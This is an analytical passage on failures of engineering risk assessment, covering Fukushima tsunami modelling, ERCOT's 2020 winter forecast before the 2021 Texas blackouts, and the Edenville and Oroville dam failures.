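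The magnitude 9 rupture falls under "fixed assumption" in the labels used earlier. The model already included magnitude and joint rupture, so the committee could have described the event without adding a new variable or mechanism. In a later edition of its tsunami guidelines, JSCE acknowledged that its engineers and researchers had been unable to estimate the event's scale. The assumption was also old. Lincoln Daily News (2011) reports that in an early assessment, TEPCO's experts put the limit for the nearest fault at magnitude 8.6. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about four times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.6.

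However, the committee's tree could give a high wave some probability even without including the right earthquake. The committee had compared calculated wave heights with the marks left by 11 historical tsunamis, and found that real heights typically differed from calculated ones by a factor of about 1.45 either way. The tree included this scatter. For a calculated wave of 5.7 metres, the scatter alone gives a chance of about 6 per cent that the real wave exceeds 10 metres, and about 0.5 per cent that it exceeds 15. The tree also branched on whether the scatter has a limit. On the branch that cut off the most extreme 1 per cent at each end, a calculated wave of 5.7 metres gave no chance of a real wave above 13.4 metres.

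So the label depends on the question. A flood at the plant was in the outcome space and on the logic tree, but its probability was wrong. The committee did entirely exclude tsunamis caused by undersea landslides and collapsing volcanoes, on the grounds that earthquakes cause most of the tsunami danger around Japan.

### What TEPCO had calculated

In July 2006 Toshiaki Sakai and other engineers from TEPCO and a subsidiary presented *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* at a conference in Miami. They applied the logic-tree method because, they explained, a wave could still exceed the design height a company had fixed. According to the Express Tribune's *Japan engineers knew tsunami could overwhelm Fukushima plant*, their main result for Fukushima Daiichi was a roughly 10 per cent chance, on the most conservative assumptions, that a tsunami would test or overrun the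 plant's defences within 50 years.

That is about 0.2 per cent a year, or once in 475 years. The figure came from the pessimistic branches of the logic tree, and a wave slightly above the design height would not by itself have melted a core. It was still striking for an industry that estimated one core melt in tens of thousands of reactor-years.

The design height had already risen since the 1960s. The Science Council of Japan, the country's national academy, set out the history in *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), a review of tsunami precautions at nuclear plants. The heights below are measured from the local harbour datum, which puts the ground around reactors 1 to 4 at 10 metres.

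| Year | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Height observed nearby in the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | JSCE's method for calculating a worst case | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial: the earthquake of 869 | 8.9–9.2 m |
| 2008 | Trial: the 1896 earthquake, moved to the trench off Fukushima | 9.3–10.2 m near reactors 2 and 5, 15.7 m at the southern edge |
| 2009 | JSCE's method with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m |
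| 2011 | The tsunami | about 14–15 m around most of the main buildings |

The 2011 figure comes from TEPCO's early survey, quoted in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Epstein, 2011). The water around the buildings was four to five metres deep.

TEPCO raised pumps and sealed their motors in response to the 2002 and 2009 figures, but it did not act on the 2008 trials in the same way. The trials went ahead because the government had revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006 and asked operators to check their plants again, this time for tsunamis too. The second trial predicted water 2.6 metres deep around the reactor 4 building. TEPCO asked JSCE to develop a proper source model for that part of the trench, and gave the regulator the result on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

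The company also knew what such a flood would do. In 2006 the regulator and its technical agency asked what would happen if the sea rose one metre above a plant's ground level, and TEPCO answered that the power equipment would fail. In 2007 the agency took 16 real incidents from plants around the world and calculated how likely each would be to damage a core if it happened at a Japanese plant. One was the 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France. For boiling-water reactors of the type used in Fukushima's units 2 to 5, the flood gave a 3.5 per cent chance of core damage, while each of the other 15 incidents gave a chance of less than one in a hundred million.

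The 3.5 per cent figure was probably too low for Fukushima, because the agency assumed that grid power would return within 8 to 24 hours. That is reasonable after a storm, but a tsunami usually follows an earthquake, and an earthquake large enough to cause a tsunami that floods the generators is also likely to bring down the power lines.

After the accident, researchers at Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, ran a probabilistic analysis for a point off Fukushima as if it were the day before the tsunami. With the older kind of source model, a wave like the one in 2011 had an annual frequency below one in a million. Other modellers later added an earthquake of the 2011 type to a logic tree and estimated that the wave recorded off Fukushima would occur about once every 600 years. The two results aren't for exactly the same quantity, but a gap that large comes mostly from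 which earthquakes the modellers included.

### The warnings of 2002 and 869

The trial calculation that gave 15.7 metres used a government assessment of the Japan Trench published six years earlier, in July 2002. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body set up after the Kobe earthquake of 1995, had concluded in this long-term assessment that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere between northern Sanriku and Boso, including off Fukushima. Three such earthquakes had happened in about 400 years, or one every 133 years or so, which gives a 20 per cent chance of another somewhere along the trench in the next 30 years.

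Other specialists objected at once. A court judgment in a file from Japan's education ministry, MEXT (2026), describes a letter that one critic sent to the chairman of the responsible committee on 8 August 2002. The critic doubted that the 1611 earthquake was of the same type as the others. Without it, there would be only two examples. The critic also argued that the assessment was far more uncertain than earlier ones for other coasts and should be labelled that way. Putting it straight into the national hazard map would be dangerous, the critic wrote, and what scientists did not know should stay marked as unknown. The chairman replied two weeks later. He defended the reading of 1611, accepted that the uncertainty was a problem, and promised to study how to express it.

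Engineers had no procedure for using a stretch of coast marked "unknown", though the critic had a good point about how much authority an official forecast carries. JSCE's 2002 worst-case method used a set of reference earthquakes that included none along the trench off Fukushima. In the calculation that fixed the height of the defences, not knowing whether earthquakes happened there therefore had the same effect as assuming they didn't.

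According to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, JSCE instead took up the assessment in its probabilistic work, since it had no source model for the area, and made it one branch among several in a weighted tree. TEPCO, according to Epstein, did not use the probabilistic method for design because JSCE had not yet formally adopted it. The government's view therefore had no weight in the method that was used to set design heights.

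The second warning came from sand that the tsunami of 869 had carried up to four kilometres inland across the Sendai plain. Deseret News' *Nuclear plant downplayed tsunami risk* describes a 2001 paper on this sand. The paper estimated waves of about eight metres at Soma, 40 kilometres north of the plant, and reported two older layers of sand, which suggested three giant tsunamis in 3,000 years. The JSCE committee added an 869-type earthquake to its 2009 tree, with a central recurrence interval of 850 years. TEPCO's trial calculation for such an earthquake gave a tsunami height of 8.9 to 9.2 metres, which would have flooded the seawater pumps but stopped just short of the reactor buildings.

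### A failure of modelling, or a failure to act

After the accident, TEPCO said in its defence that it had had no proper model to act on. *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, in Nuclear Engineering International, quotes a spokesman as saying that the trial calculation was voluntary and assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The company had taken an earthquake from one part of the trench and moved it to another part where none had been recorded. It had then asked the relevant professional society to improve the model, as a careful engineer might do with a doubtful result.

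Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who led the panel behind the 2002 assessment, rejects this. In *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波* (Shimazaki, 2017), an article on how officials left a predicted tsunami out of their planning, he points out that the trial's 15.7 metres was close to the height of the 2011 tsunami. He concludes that the forecast was sound and that the government's errors of judgement led to the disaster. The Association for the Study of Failure, a Japanese group that analyses accidents, distinguishes between whether anyone could have predicted a magnitude 9 earthquake and whether anyone could have predicted a giant tsunami at the plant, and only the second question matters for the reactors.

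The match was partly lucky, because the trial's highest figure was for the southern edge of the site. In front of the reactors, the figure was only 9 to 10 metres. The real tsunami came from a much larger rupture and swept over the whole sea front. A wall built to fit the 2008 results might have been high in the south but low in front of the reactors, where water also came in.

The argument is therefore about what kind of action TEPCO should have taken. A wall has to be as high as the wave, so it will be too low if the model underestimates the wave's height. Watertight doors, or a generator on higher ground, would have helped against a wide range of waves, including some that nobody had modelled. The Science Council criticises the operators and the regulator for focusing on whether a tsunami could exceed the site level and putting too little effort into how to prevent a severe accident if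 one did. It says that operators should respond in some way even to findings still at the research stage if the possible consequences are grave enough.

Japanese courts have divided over the same points:

- **The state.** In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three justices to one that the government did not owe damages to evacuees. The majority did not settle whether the 2002 assessment was reliable. They reasoned that the regulator would have ordered a sea wall to match the 2008 trial, and that the real tsunami would probably have flooded the plant anyway.
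- **The executives, in a civil case.** In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The judges found the 2002 assessment credible enough to require action, and thought that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025.
- **The executives, in a criminal case.** The Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them in 2019, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of the two still living.

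The courts were applying legal tests of negligence and causation, so their rulings don't decide whether the engineering was good. But the Supreme Court's 2022 reasoning is relevant to stated uncertainty. If the majority was right, a sea defence based on the modelled tsunami height would have been inadequate even if its designers had taken the minority view among experts seriously and planned for the worst model that experts found credible.

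On this evidence, the models failed to anticipate the magnitude 9 rupture, and reweighting the logic tree would not have fixed that. The generators were exposed to a wave above 10 metres mostly because TEPCO failed to act. It already had an estimate of such a wave and knew what the wave would do, and it had an official source indicating that the event was possible and roughly how often to expect it.

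### Can one earthquake refute a hazard map?

Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, made a broader criticism of Japan's official hazard maps in an April 2011 *Nature* article, which Epstein quotes at length. The maps assume that each zone has its own characteristic earthquake, which recurs at roughly the same size. Geller noted that all the earthquakes that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 struck places to which the maps gave a relatively low probability. He called the maps and the methods behind them "flawed" and wanted the government to discard them. In 2012, Seth Stein, Geller and Mian Liu extended the criticism with examples from other countries, including the 2008 Sichuan and 2010 Haiti earthquakes.

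Defenders of the maps, including Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda, replied that one event cannot refute a probability. A map that gives a town a 2 per cent chance of strong shaking has not failed if that shaking occurs. Critics who look at a map only after an earthquake will also tend to pick out the places where it did worst, and if a map covers enough places, something improbable is bound to happen at one of them.

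An official table from January 2011, reproduced by Epstein, allows a rough check of that reply. It lists the chance of very strong shaking within 30 years at 18 Japanese nuclear sites and reactors. The figure for Hamaoka, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, is 84 per cent. The other 17 figures add up to only 21 per cent, so shaking at one of those would have been a mild surprise. But Fukushima Daiichi is one of six entries at 0.0 per cent. Allowing for rounding, each of the six had a chance below 0.05 per cent, and together they had less than 0.3 per cent in 30 years. Shaking of about that strength reached Fukushima Daiichi within ten weeks.

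This doesn't strictly refute the table, but it is strong evidence against it. Suppose someone favoured the table by 99 to 1 over a rival model that gave Fukushima Daiichi a 5 per cent chance of such an earthquake. The earthquake was at least 100 times more likely under the rival, so afterwards the odds would be about even. The defenders' reply works well for moderate probabilities, but it works badly for very small ones because a single event can then outweigh a great deal of earlier confidence.

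Epstein also complained that the table gave single numbers without showing how uncertain they were. Giving a range would have been more honest, but it would still have missed any rupture that the models left out. Stein and his co-authors proposed a test that does not depend on the modellers' account of their uncertainty. They would compare a detailed map's record with that of a crude map that spreads the hazard evenly over the whole country, and trust the detail only if the detailed map did better.

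## Texas, February 2021, and a winter forecast whose worst case was too mild

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the power grid for most of Texas. During a long freeze in mid-February 2021, so many power plants failed that ERCOT had to order blackouts lasting almost three days. Three months earlier, it had published a forecast of whether the state would have enough electricity that winter. ERCOT stated its uncertainty as four scenarios without probabilities, whereas the Japanese tsunami modellers had put weights on their rival models. The last scenario combined very high demand with unusually many plant failures.

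### The November 2020 assessment

Supply has to match demand at every moment, so the assessment focused on the hour of highest demand. ERCOT (2020) added up the generation it expected to have, then subtracted demand and an allowance for plants out of service. The figures are in megawatts (MW), and for scale, each of the state's four nuclear reactors produces between 1,200 and 1,400 MW.

| Scenario | Supply | Demand | Plant outages | Lost wind power | Left over |
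|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 82,513 | 57,699 | 8,616 | 0 | 16,198 |
| Low wind | 82,513 | 57,699 | 8,616 | 5,279 | 10,919 |
| Extreme demand | 82,513 | 67,208 | 9,413 | 0 | 5,892 |
| Extreme demand and outages | 82,513 | 67,208 | 13,953 | 0 | 1,352 |

The base case assumed the average weather at the winter peaks of 2004 to 2018. For extreme demand, ERCOT used the winter of 2011, when a severe freeze hit the state. It took the plant outages from the three most recent winters.

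In the last scenario, ERCOT set unplanned outages at their 95th percentile. That level was less extreme than it sounds because the data covered the early hours of every winter weekday, including mild ones. Three winters contain roughly 190 such mornings, so outages would have passed that level on about ten of them. ERCOT then added an allowance for plants that had run short of fuel on one cold morning in January 2018.

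ERCOT concluded that it would have enough generation. Even so, its last scenario left less than 2,300 MW to spare, the level at which it expected to declare the first stage of an emergency and call for voluntary reductions in demand. None of the scenarios combined low wind with the other two extremes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversee the reliability of US grids, later investigated the blackouts. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), points out that this combination would have shown a shortage of 3,927 MW, which ERCOT could have calculated from numbers it already had.

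### The worst case beside the storm

Temperatures fell to about −14 °C in Austin and −12 °C in Houston. The right-hand column comes from the investigation.

| Quantity | ERCOT's most pessimistic figure | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 69,871 MW met; an estimated 76,819 MW without the cuts |
| Generation unavailable | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW on average for over two days |
| Wind output | 1,791 MW | 3,100 MW on average during the blackouts, about 500 MW at the lowest |
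| Power cut to customers | None | Up to 20,000 MW |
| Duration | One peak hour | Over 70 hours of cuts |

More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. At least 210 people died, according to a July 2021 count. Most of the deaths were connected to the blackouts, and causes included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at between $80 billion and $130 billion.

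The two outage figures are not quite comparable, because the 34,000 MW includes wind farms and ERCOT's 13,953 MW does not. Adding ERCOT's low-wind allowance brings its figure to 19,232 MW, still little more than half of what the state lost.

Either error alone would have been enough to cause blackouts. If outages had matched ERCOT's forecast, actual demand would still have left Texas about 8,300 MW short. If demand had matched ERCOT's extreme forecast, the actual outages would have left it about 18,700 MW short. FERC and NERC trace the demand error to the historical sample. Most southern winters are mild, and demand climbs steeply only on the few days cold enough for people to turn on electric resistance heaters.

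### How the cold, the gas wells and the blackouts fed one another

The freeze reached the gas fields first. Natural gas comes out of the ground with some water, which can freeze and block the well. Wells in the region began to fail around 7 February, and over the following days ice on turbine blades stopped many wind farms. Enough other plants kept running to meet demand for a week.

On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record, and overnight many plants began to fail. Many of them measure pressure through thin tubes of water called sensing lines. If the water freezes, the control system receives a false reading and may shut the plant down. A coal unit producing 577 MW shut down because frozen lines made the water level in its steam drum look too high. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, 81 per cent of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the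 minimum the unit was supposedly designed for.

A shortage of power slows the generators, and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles per second. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT ordered its first 1,000 MW of cuts in demand, but plants kept failing and the frequency fell below 59.4. Texas rules let plants disconnect after nine minutes at that level to avoid damage. If they had, the grid would have lost about 17,000 MW at once and might have collapsed entirely. Operators cut enough demand to bring the frequency back up after a little over four minutes. ERCOT could import little power because its links to other grids carry only about 1,000 MW. The two neighbouring operators together imported nearly 13,000 MW and cut far less demand.

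ERCOT tells local utilities how much demand to cut, and the utilities choose which lines to switch off. Most of the gas production and processing sites the investigators surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. The form for claiming that status excluded "field services", which may have discouraged producers from applying. The blackouts therefore stopped some of the equipment that supplied gas to power plants, which reduced the plants' output and worsened the power shortage.

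Suppose, for illustration, that every 1,000 MW of power cuts removes 100 MW of generation by stopping gas equipment. Operators must then cut another 100 MW, which removes a further 10 MW of generation, and so on, bringing the total cuts to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 1,111 MW.

The size of this feedback is uncertain. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70 per cent below the January average. Across the whole region, loss of electricity accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the fall in production, and freezing and other direct effects of the weather for 58 per cent. FERC and NERC could not tell how much of the electricity loss came from deliberate cuts and how much from power lines the storm had knocked out. They did find that 60 per cent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had already lost output before ERCOT cut off any customers, so the cold started the gas shortage and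 the blackouts then made it worse.

### What the assessment left out

| Link in the chain | In ERCOT's assessment? |
|---|---|
| Cold raises demand | Yes, up to the level of the 2011 winter |
| Texas can import little power | Yes, with an allowance of 838 MW |
| Cold disables many plants together | Only as far as the last three winters showed it |
| Cold reduces the gas supply | A fixed allowance for plants in north Texas |
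| Wind fails while other plants are failing | No, low wind had its own scenario |
| Blackouts reduce the gas supply | No |
| The shortage lasts for days | No |

ERCOT based its outage figure on totals for the whole system, so the figure included any joint failures that had happened in those three winters. This avoided the mistake in the example of the two hospital generators, which was to multiply failure rates as if they were independent. But none of the three winters had brought a freeze bad enough to force blackouts in Texas.

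The size of the outages was a fixed assumption. ERCOT could have entered 34,000 MW on the model's line for outages, but every scenario kept the number below 14,000. ERCOT gave its scenarios no weights and warned readers not to take them as a guide to likelihood, so larger outages can't be called an underweighted possibility. Duration and the feedback from blackouts to gas were missing variables. The calculation ended once it had compared supply with demand, and it could not represent the effects of a power cut.

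Of these omissions, the fixed outage figure contributed most to the forecast's error. With a realistic figure, the model would have shown a large shortage even without the gas feedback. Adding the feedback but keeping the old figure would still have produced a small surplus, because the model would have had no blackouts to trigger the feedback.

### The warnings of 1989 and 2011

In early February 2011, cold weather stopped or limited 193 generating units in ERCOT within two days. At the worst point, about a third of the fleet was unavailable, and ERCOT cut 4,000 MW of load, affecting 3.2 million customers. As in 2021, grid operators expected no problem because reserves looked adequate on paper.

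FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) treats the 2011 freeze as a repeat of December 1989, when a comparable cold spell forced ERCOT's first system-wide rolling blackouts. After the 1989 blackouts, the state regulator recommended better protection against cold but did not require it, and plant owners gradually let the measures lapse. Many of the generators that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011.

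The 2011 investigators also found that blackouts and other power cuts caused or contributed to 29 per cent of the lost gas production in the Permian Basin and 27 per cent in the Fort Worth Basin, two of the main gas fields in Texas. They thought one storm was too little evidence for specific rules on how the gas and power industries should depend on each other, but they recommended that utilities review which gas facilities they treat as critical. After a near miss in January 2018, another federal inquiry urged planners to study harsher scenarios and to exclude plants known to fail in the cold from those scenarios.

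ERCOT's assessment took its extreme demand from the 2011 winter but its extreme outages from later, easier winters. Unplanned outages in ERCOT had reached 14,702 MW at the worst moment in 2011. If ERCOT had used that figure in its last scenario, along with the 4,074 MW it allowed for planned maintenance, the surplus of 1,352 MW would have become a shortage of about 3,500 MW.

The storm undermined a reasonable case for leaving the old outages out. Plant owners had repaired and insulated equipment after 2011, and ERCOT had begun spot checks of their winter preparations, so the fleet of 2020 could be expected to cope better. But during the storm, about 82 per cent of the companies that had sent ERCOT a declaration of winter readiness had at least one unit fail or lose output because something froze. Over 40 per cent of plant owners and operators in ERCOT and the neighbouring part of Louisiana,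 Mississippi and nearby states told investigators that they had not adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 report or from NERC's winter guideline.

The weather was also foreseeable. ERCOT's meteorologist began warning on 28 January that mid-February could bring temperatures like those of 2011, and Houston had been colder in 1989.

### Measuring how plants fail together

Researchers had also shown before the storm that the usual way of planning reserves missed this kind of event. Planners commonly take each plant's failure rate over the past five years and apply it to every hour of the coming year, as if plants failed independently of the weather and of one another. Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019) tested that practice in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, using hourly records from 1995 to early 2018 for 1,845 generators in PJM, the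 largest US electricity market, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic.

In their model, each generator is either available or at least partly out of service. Two probabilities govern what happens in the next hour: the chance that a working generator stays available, and the chance that a failed one stays out. Both can vary with the local temperature and with total demand, x, through the logistic function:

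probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

The function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated the coefficients β separately for each generator to capture how strongly that generator responds. At a given temperature and level of demand, generators still fail independently. But a cold night raises the chance of failure at hundreds of them at once, so the model produces clusters of outages without a separate state for every possible combination.

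Murphy and colleagues kept the 1,111 generators that had failed often enough for a reliable estimate. Temperature had a statistically significant effect on the chance of failure for 69 per cent of them. Every type except nuclear did worse in extreme cold than the standard method assumes, with gas and diesel plants affected most.

They then simulated the fleet 5,000 times and compared the results with what had happened. For 2016 to 2018, which they had not used to fit the model, the weekly correlation between its middle estimate and the capacity actually out of service was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the standard method. The standard method's 95 per cent band was wider, at 5 per cent of installed capacity against 3.1 per cent, yet the method would have left the grid short of reserves in about ten events since 2000 and bought too much the rest of the time.

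The new model had gaps too, with no variable for storm damage or fuel supply. Its two largest underestimates were for Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the extreme cold of January 2014, when many plants ran out of fuel. Fuel supply is the more important gap for Texas, where gas shortages were a major cause of the 2021 outages. *Modeling Dependent Outages of Electric Power Plants*, which used outage records from ERCOT and the western US, did allow for shared fuel shortages and found strong evidence that outages depend on the fuel that plants use.

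### Changes after the storm

In March 2021 ERCOT announced harsher scenarios, in *New, more extreme scenarios incorporated into seasonal assessments for holistic view* (2021). At first they were still too mild. S&P Global (2021) reported that the highest demand in the next winter's assessment was 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW less than the estimate for the February storm.

A year later, ERCOT (2022) included the 2021 weather in its averages and added scenarios for unlikely but severe events. Its base forecast for the winter of 2022–23 was 67,398 MW, slightly higher than its extreme forecast two years earlier. The grid could be short by 9,000 MW or more if high demand coincided with unexpected plant failures and little wind, according to *ERCOT says grid still vulnerable*, from the Texas news site MyRGV. The 2020 assessment had not included this combination, and the new one showed that Texas could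 face blackouts again.

Texas also passed a law in June 2021 that told regulators to map the gas facilities that power plants depend on and decide which of them should keep their electricity during blackouts. Only facilities prepared for severe weather can qualify. The law also required power plants, and the gas facilities that directly supply them, to prepare for winter and undergo inspections. FERC and NERC estimated that protecting instruments, sensing lines and turbine blades against ice could have reduced the generating capacity affected by outages in ERCOT by 67 per cent. Like the watertight doors that Fukushima lacked, this protection helps even in a freeze that no scenario describes.

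## The Edenville Dam, 2020, and a failure mechanism missing from the inspectors' list

The reactor, tsunami and grid models all produced numbers, but engineers who review US hydroelectric dams have worked mostly with a list of ways a dam could fail. A small team writes the list, judges which failures deserve attention, and plans inspections and repairs around them. On 19 May 2020 the Edenville Dam in Michigan collapsed by a mechanism that was not on its list.

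### How a dam safety review works

FERC, one of the two bodies that investigated the Texas blackouts, also licenses hydroelectric dams. Its staff inspect them every year, and every five years an independent consultant does a fuller review. At Edenville, from 2005 on, that review included a *potential failure mode analysis*. A failure mode is a sequence of events, from the first cause to the release of water. For example, water seeps through an earth embankment and carries soil into a drain pipe, leaving a hollow that grows until the embankment gives way.

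FERC describes the analysis as a guided discussion among the owner's representatives, any consultants they use and the FERC inspector, who have all studied the dam's records. In training slides, FERC (2020) encourages "negative thinking", so that participants imagine every possible way the dam could fail. They then put each failure mode into one of four categories. Edenville's team produced 15 in 2005:

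| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 3 | A flood flows over the top of the embankment |
| Considered but not highlighted | 7 | Operators fail to open the spillway gates properly |
| More information needed | 2 | An earthquake liquefies the embankment |
| Ruled out | 3 | The lake passes its record level and a slope fails |

The owner bases its monitoring programme on the list. FERC wants the owner to use instruments and inspections to look for early signs of the failures the team has identified.

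The list therefore serves as an outcome space, but it has less structure than the event trees of the 1975 reactor study because each entry has a category instead of a probability. The categories also don't include an estimate of how many mechanisms the team has missed. According to FERC's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2021), it is difficult for any team to be fully comprehensive. Its members may lack imagination or the right experience, and describing each failure as a single chain of events can hide interactions between parts of the dam.

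### The collapse

The Edenville Dam dated from the 1920s and held back Wixom Lake with about 1.8 kilometres of earth embankment. FERC hired five engineers to investigate its failure. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the storm as heavy but not extreme. About 11 centimetres of rain fell in two days, which happens there once in 25 to 50 years. The rain caused a flood expected only once in 100 to 200 years, probably because a cold spell had left some of the ground frozen. About 35 per cent of the rain ran off into the rivers, compared with 12 per cent in a larger storm in September 1986.

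The lake rose 1.7 metres above its normal level and 0.9 metres above the record set in 1929. It was still 0.3 to 0.5 metres below the crest of the dam when, at about 5:35 p.m., a section 12 to 24 metres wide slid away in less than ten seconds. The escaping water destroyed the Sanford Dam downstream about three hours later. Flesher (2022) reports that 10,000 people had to leave, that the flood destroyed 150 homes and that damage exceeded $200 million. Nobody died. The county's emergency manager had been uneasy about the reports from the dam and had begun evacuations the night before.

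### How wet sand loses its strength

A sand slope stands because of friction between the grains. The friction depends on how hard the grains press together, and water in the gaps between them carries part of the load:

strength = (pressure from the weight above − water pressure) × tan φ

Here φ is the friction angle, a property of the sand. Engineers had used 34.5 degrees for Edenville, which makes tan φ about 0.69. Suppose the weight above exerts 100 kilopascals and the water 20. The strength is then about 55 kilopascals. If the slope needs 40 kilopascals to stay up, its *factor of safety*, the strength divided by the load, is about 1.4.

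When loose sand starts to shear, its grains pack more tightly and squeeze the water between them. If the water cannot escape fast enough, its pressure rises. When the pressure reaches 80 kilopascals in this example, the sand's strength falls to about 14 kilopascals, roughly a third of the strength needed to hold the slope, and the sand flows like a liquid. Dam engineers had worried for decades that earthquakes could cause this, because shaking loads the sand faster than water can drain. *Static liquefaction* is the same kind of collapse under a steady load, such as the weight of the embankment. Standard guidance for water dams assumed that, without an earthquake, water would always drain from sand in time.

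France and colleagues concluded that static liquefaction caused the collapse after testing it against the alternatives. A local resident's film of the collapse and other photographs showed no sign that water flowing over the crest had worn away the embankment, and no muddy leak of the kind that internal erosion produces. The soil accelerated to about 5 metres per second, according to a separate analysis of the film by a team from the American Society of Civil Engineers, whereas in an ordinary slope failure it would have slumped, come to rest and slumped again. That speed is close to the 4.8 metres per second that France and colleagues calculated for a liquefied embankment. When they tested loosely packed sand from the edge of the breach in the laboratory, it abruptly lost much of its strength if they kept the water in, but not if they let the water drain.

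The laboratory result depends on how loosely the investigators packed the samples, but borings made before the failure had repeatedly found loose or very loose sand in the embankments. The investigators could not identify the exact trigger, and they acknowledge that the case would be far less conclusive without the film. They also suggest that engineers may have blamed overtopping for some earlier failures during floods that static liquefaction caused. If so, the mechanism is more common than the historical record indicates.

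### The entry that the team ruled out

The last of the 15 failure modes came close to describing the event. In it, the lake rises above its historical levels, water rises inside the embankment, and a slope fails. The 2005 team ruled this out because a 1991 calculation gave a factor of safety of 1.8 with the lake at the crest. By that calculation, the slope would have stood even if the sand had been 44 per cent weaker than the engineers assumed.

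But the 1991 engineers had analysed a single cross-section on another part of the dam, and they believed the builders had compacted the sand in layers. The 2005 team learned from old construction photographs that the builders had just dumped it, so the team asked for an earthquake study but did not reopen the slope calculation. For that study, consultants in 2010 drilled two holes very near where the dam would fail. They found loose sand and concluded that local earthquakes were too weak to liquefy it. Reviewers in 2010 and 2015 left slope failure in the "ruled out" category without comment.

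FERC had questioned the 1991 soil values in 1993 and again in 1994. The next consultant recommended borings for the summer of 1995, but France and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did them.

Most of the attention went to floods instead. FERC required the dam to pass the *probable maximum flood* without water going over the top. This is roughly the largest flood that engineers think possible at a site. Engineers had concluded as early as 1978 that the spillways were too small, but their estimates of the probable maximum flood differed by a factor of more than two. Bigger spillways would have cost $5 million to $10 million, and the company's four dams together earned less than $400,000 a year on average after expenses. After years of dispute, FERC revoked the licence in 2018, and the state of Michigan became the regulator.

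Because the requirement was pass or fail, engineers paid little attention to how often a less extreme flood might bring the lake near the crest. The 2005 team thought overtopping less likely partly because the spillways could handle roughly a 200-year flood. A flood of that size has about a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years. The capacity calculations also assumed fully open gates. In May 2020 the operators raised them only about two metres because they feared injury and damage, which left the lake about 0.3 metres higher than it would otherwise have been.

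Two of the earlier labels apply to Edenville. Static liquefaction was a missing variable, since the list had no entry for sand that liquefies without an earthquake. Slope failure at a record lake level was a fixed assumption, because the team had described it and then excluded it. The fixed assumption probably mattered more. France and colleagues applied the old method and soil values to the section that failed and got a factor of safety below FERC's minimum. The same check before the failure would probably have led the owner to flatten or buttress the slope, as owners had done elsewhere on the dam. The extra support would very likely have prevented the liquefaction too, even if the engineers had never heard of static liquefaction.

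### Known in another part of the profession

Engineers who design tailings dams, which hold mine waste, had studied static liquefaction closely after several disasters, including one near Brumadinho in Brazil that killed more than 250 people in 2019. Water dams had failed this way too, though reported cases were rare. France and colleagues list a dike at the Wachusett Dam in 1907, the Calaveras Dam in 1918 and the Fort Peck Dam in 1938. Even so, water-dam engineers did not usually consider static liquefaction, and Landers (2021), in the American Society of Civil Engineers' magazine, called the Edenville finding unexpected.

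One engineer, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Illinois under a specialist in liquefaction, had raised the problem on the same river. In 2001 a different firm reviewed the Secord Dam, upstream of Edenville, and calculated a factor of safety of 0.67 for part of its embankment if the sand liquefied. The firm recommended strengthening the embankment. Four years later, another consultant judged that the sand was not susceptible to liquefaction and dropped the recommendation. France and colleagues could find no analysis behind that judgement, and some of the newer borings showed even looser sand than the sand that had worried the first firm.

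An unknown unknown may still be familiar to people outside the team. If specialists in a neighbouring field know of a mechanism, the team can find it by inviting one of them or reading their work. At Secord this happened by luck, through one engineer's education. The later reversal shows that listing a mechanism is not enough if the next reviewer can remove it without a calculation. If nobody knows of a mechanism, no reviewer can list it, and a dam's safety depends on margins and barriers that work against many causes.

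The Edenville reviewers deserve some leniency, because they could not investigate every mechanism known to every branch of engineering, and tailings specialists still find it hard to say what sets off static liquefaction. France and colleagues call the failure "unforeseen, but not unforeseeable", which seems fair because the main warning sign, loose sand that was or could become saturated, was in the dam's records.

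### Oroville, 2017

The records were even more informative at Oroville in California, the tallest dam in the United States. On 7 February 2017, part of the concrete floor of its main spillway broke away, and the water eroded the weak rock underneath. Operators limited the flow to control the damage, and the lake rose until it spilled over the emergency spillway for the first time. About half a metre of water over the weir eroded the hillside below so fast that officials ordered an evacuation. KQED's *Oroville Panel Says Dam Officials Missed Clues to Spillway Flaws* reports 180,000 evacuees.

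The Independent Forensic Team (2018) that investigated Oroville found that the concrete had cracked almost as soon as the builders finished it, and that engineers soon regarded the cracks as normal. Geologists had documented the poor rock, but all later reviews described it as good. In 2005, after outside groups questioned the emergency spillway, the dam's owner concluded in a memo that the spillway's bedrock would not erode. Repeated inspections and failure mode analyses did not adequately identify the failures that began in 2017.

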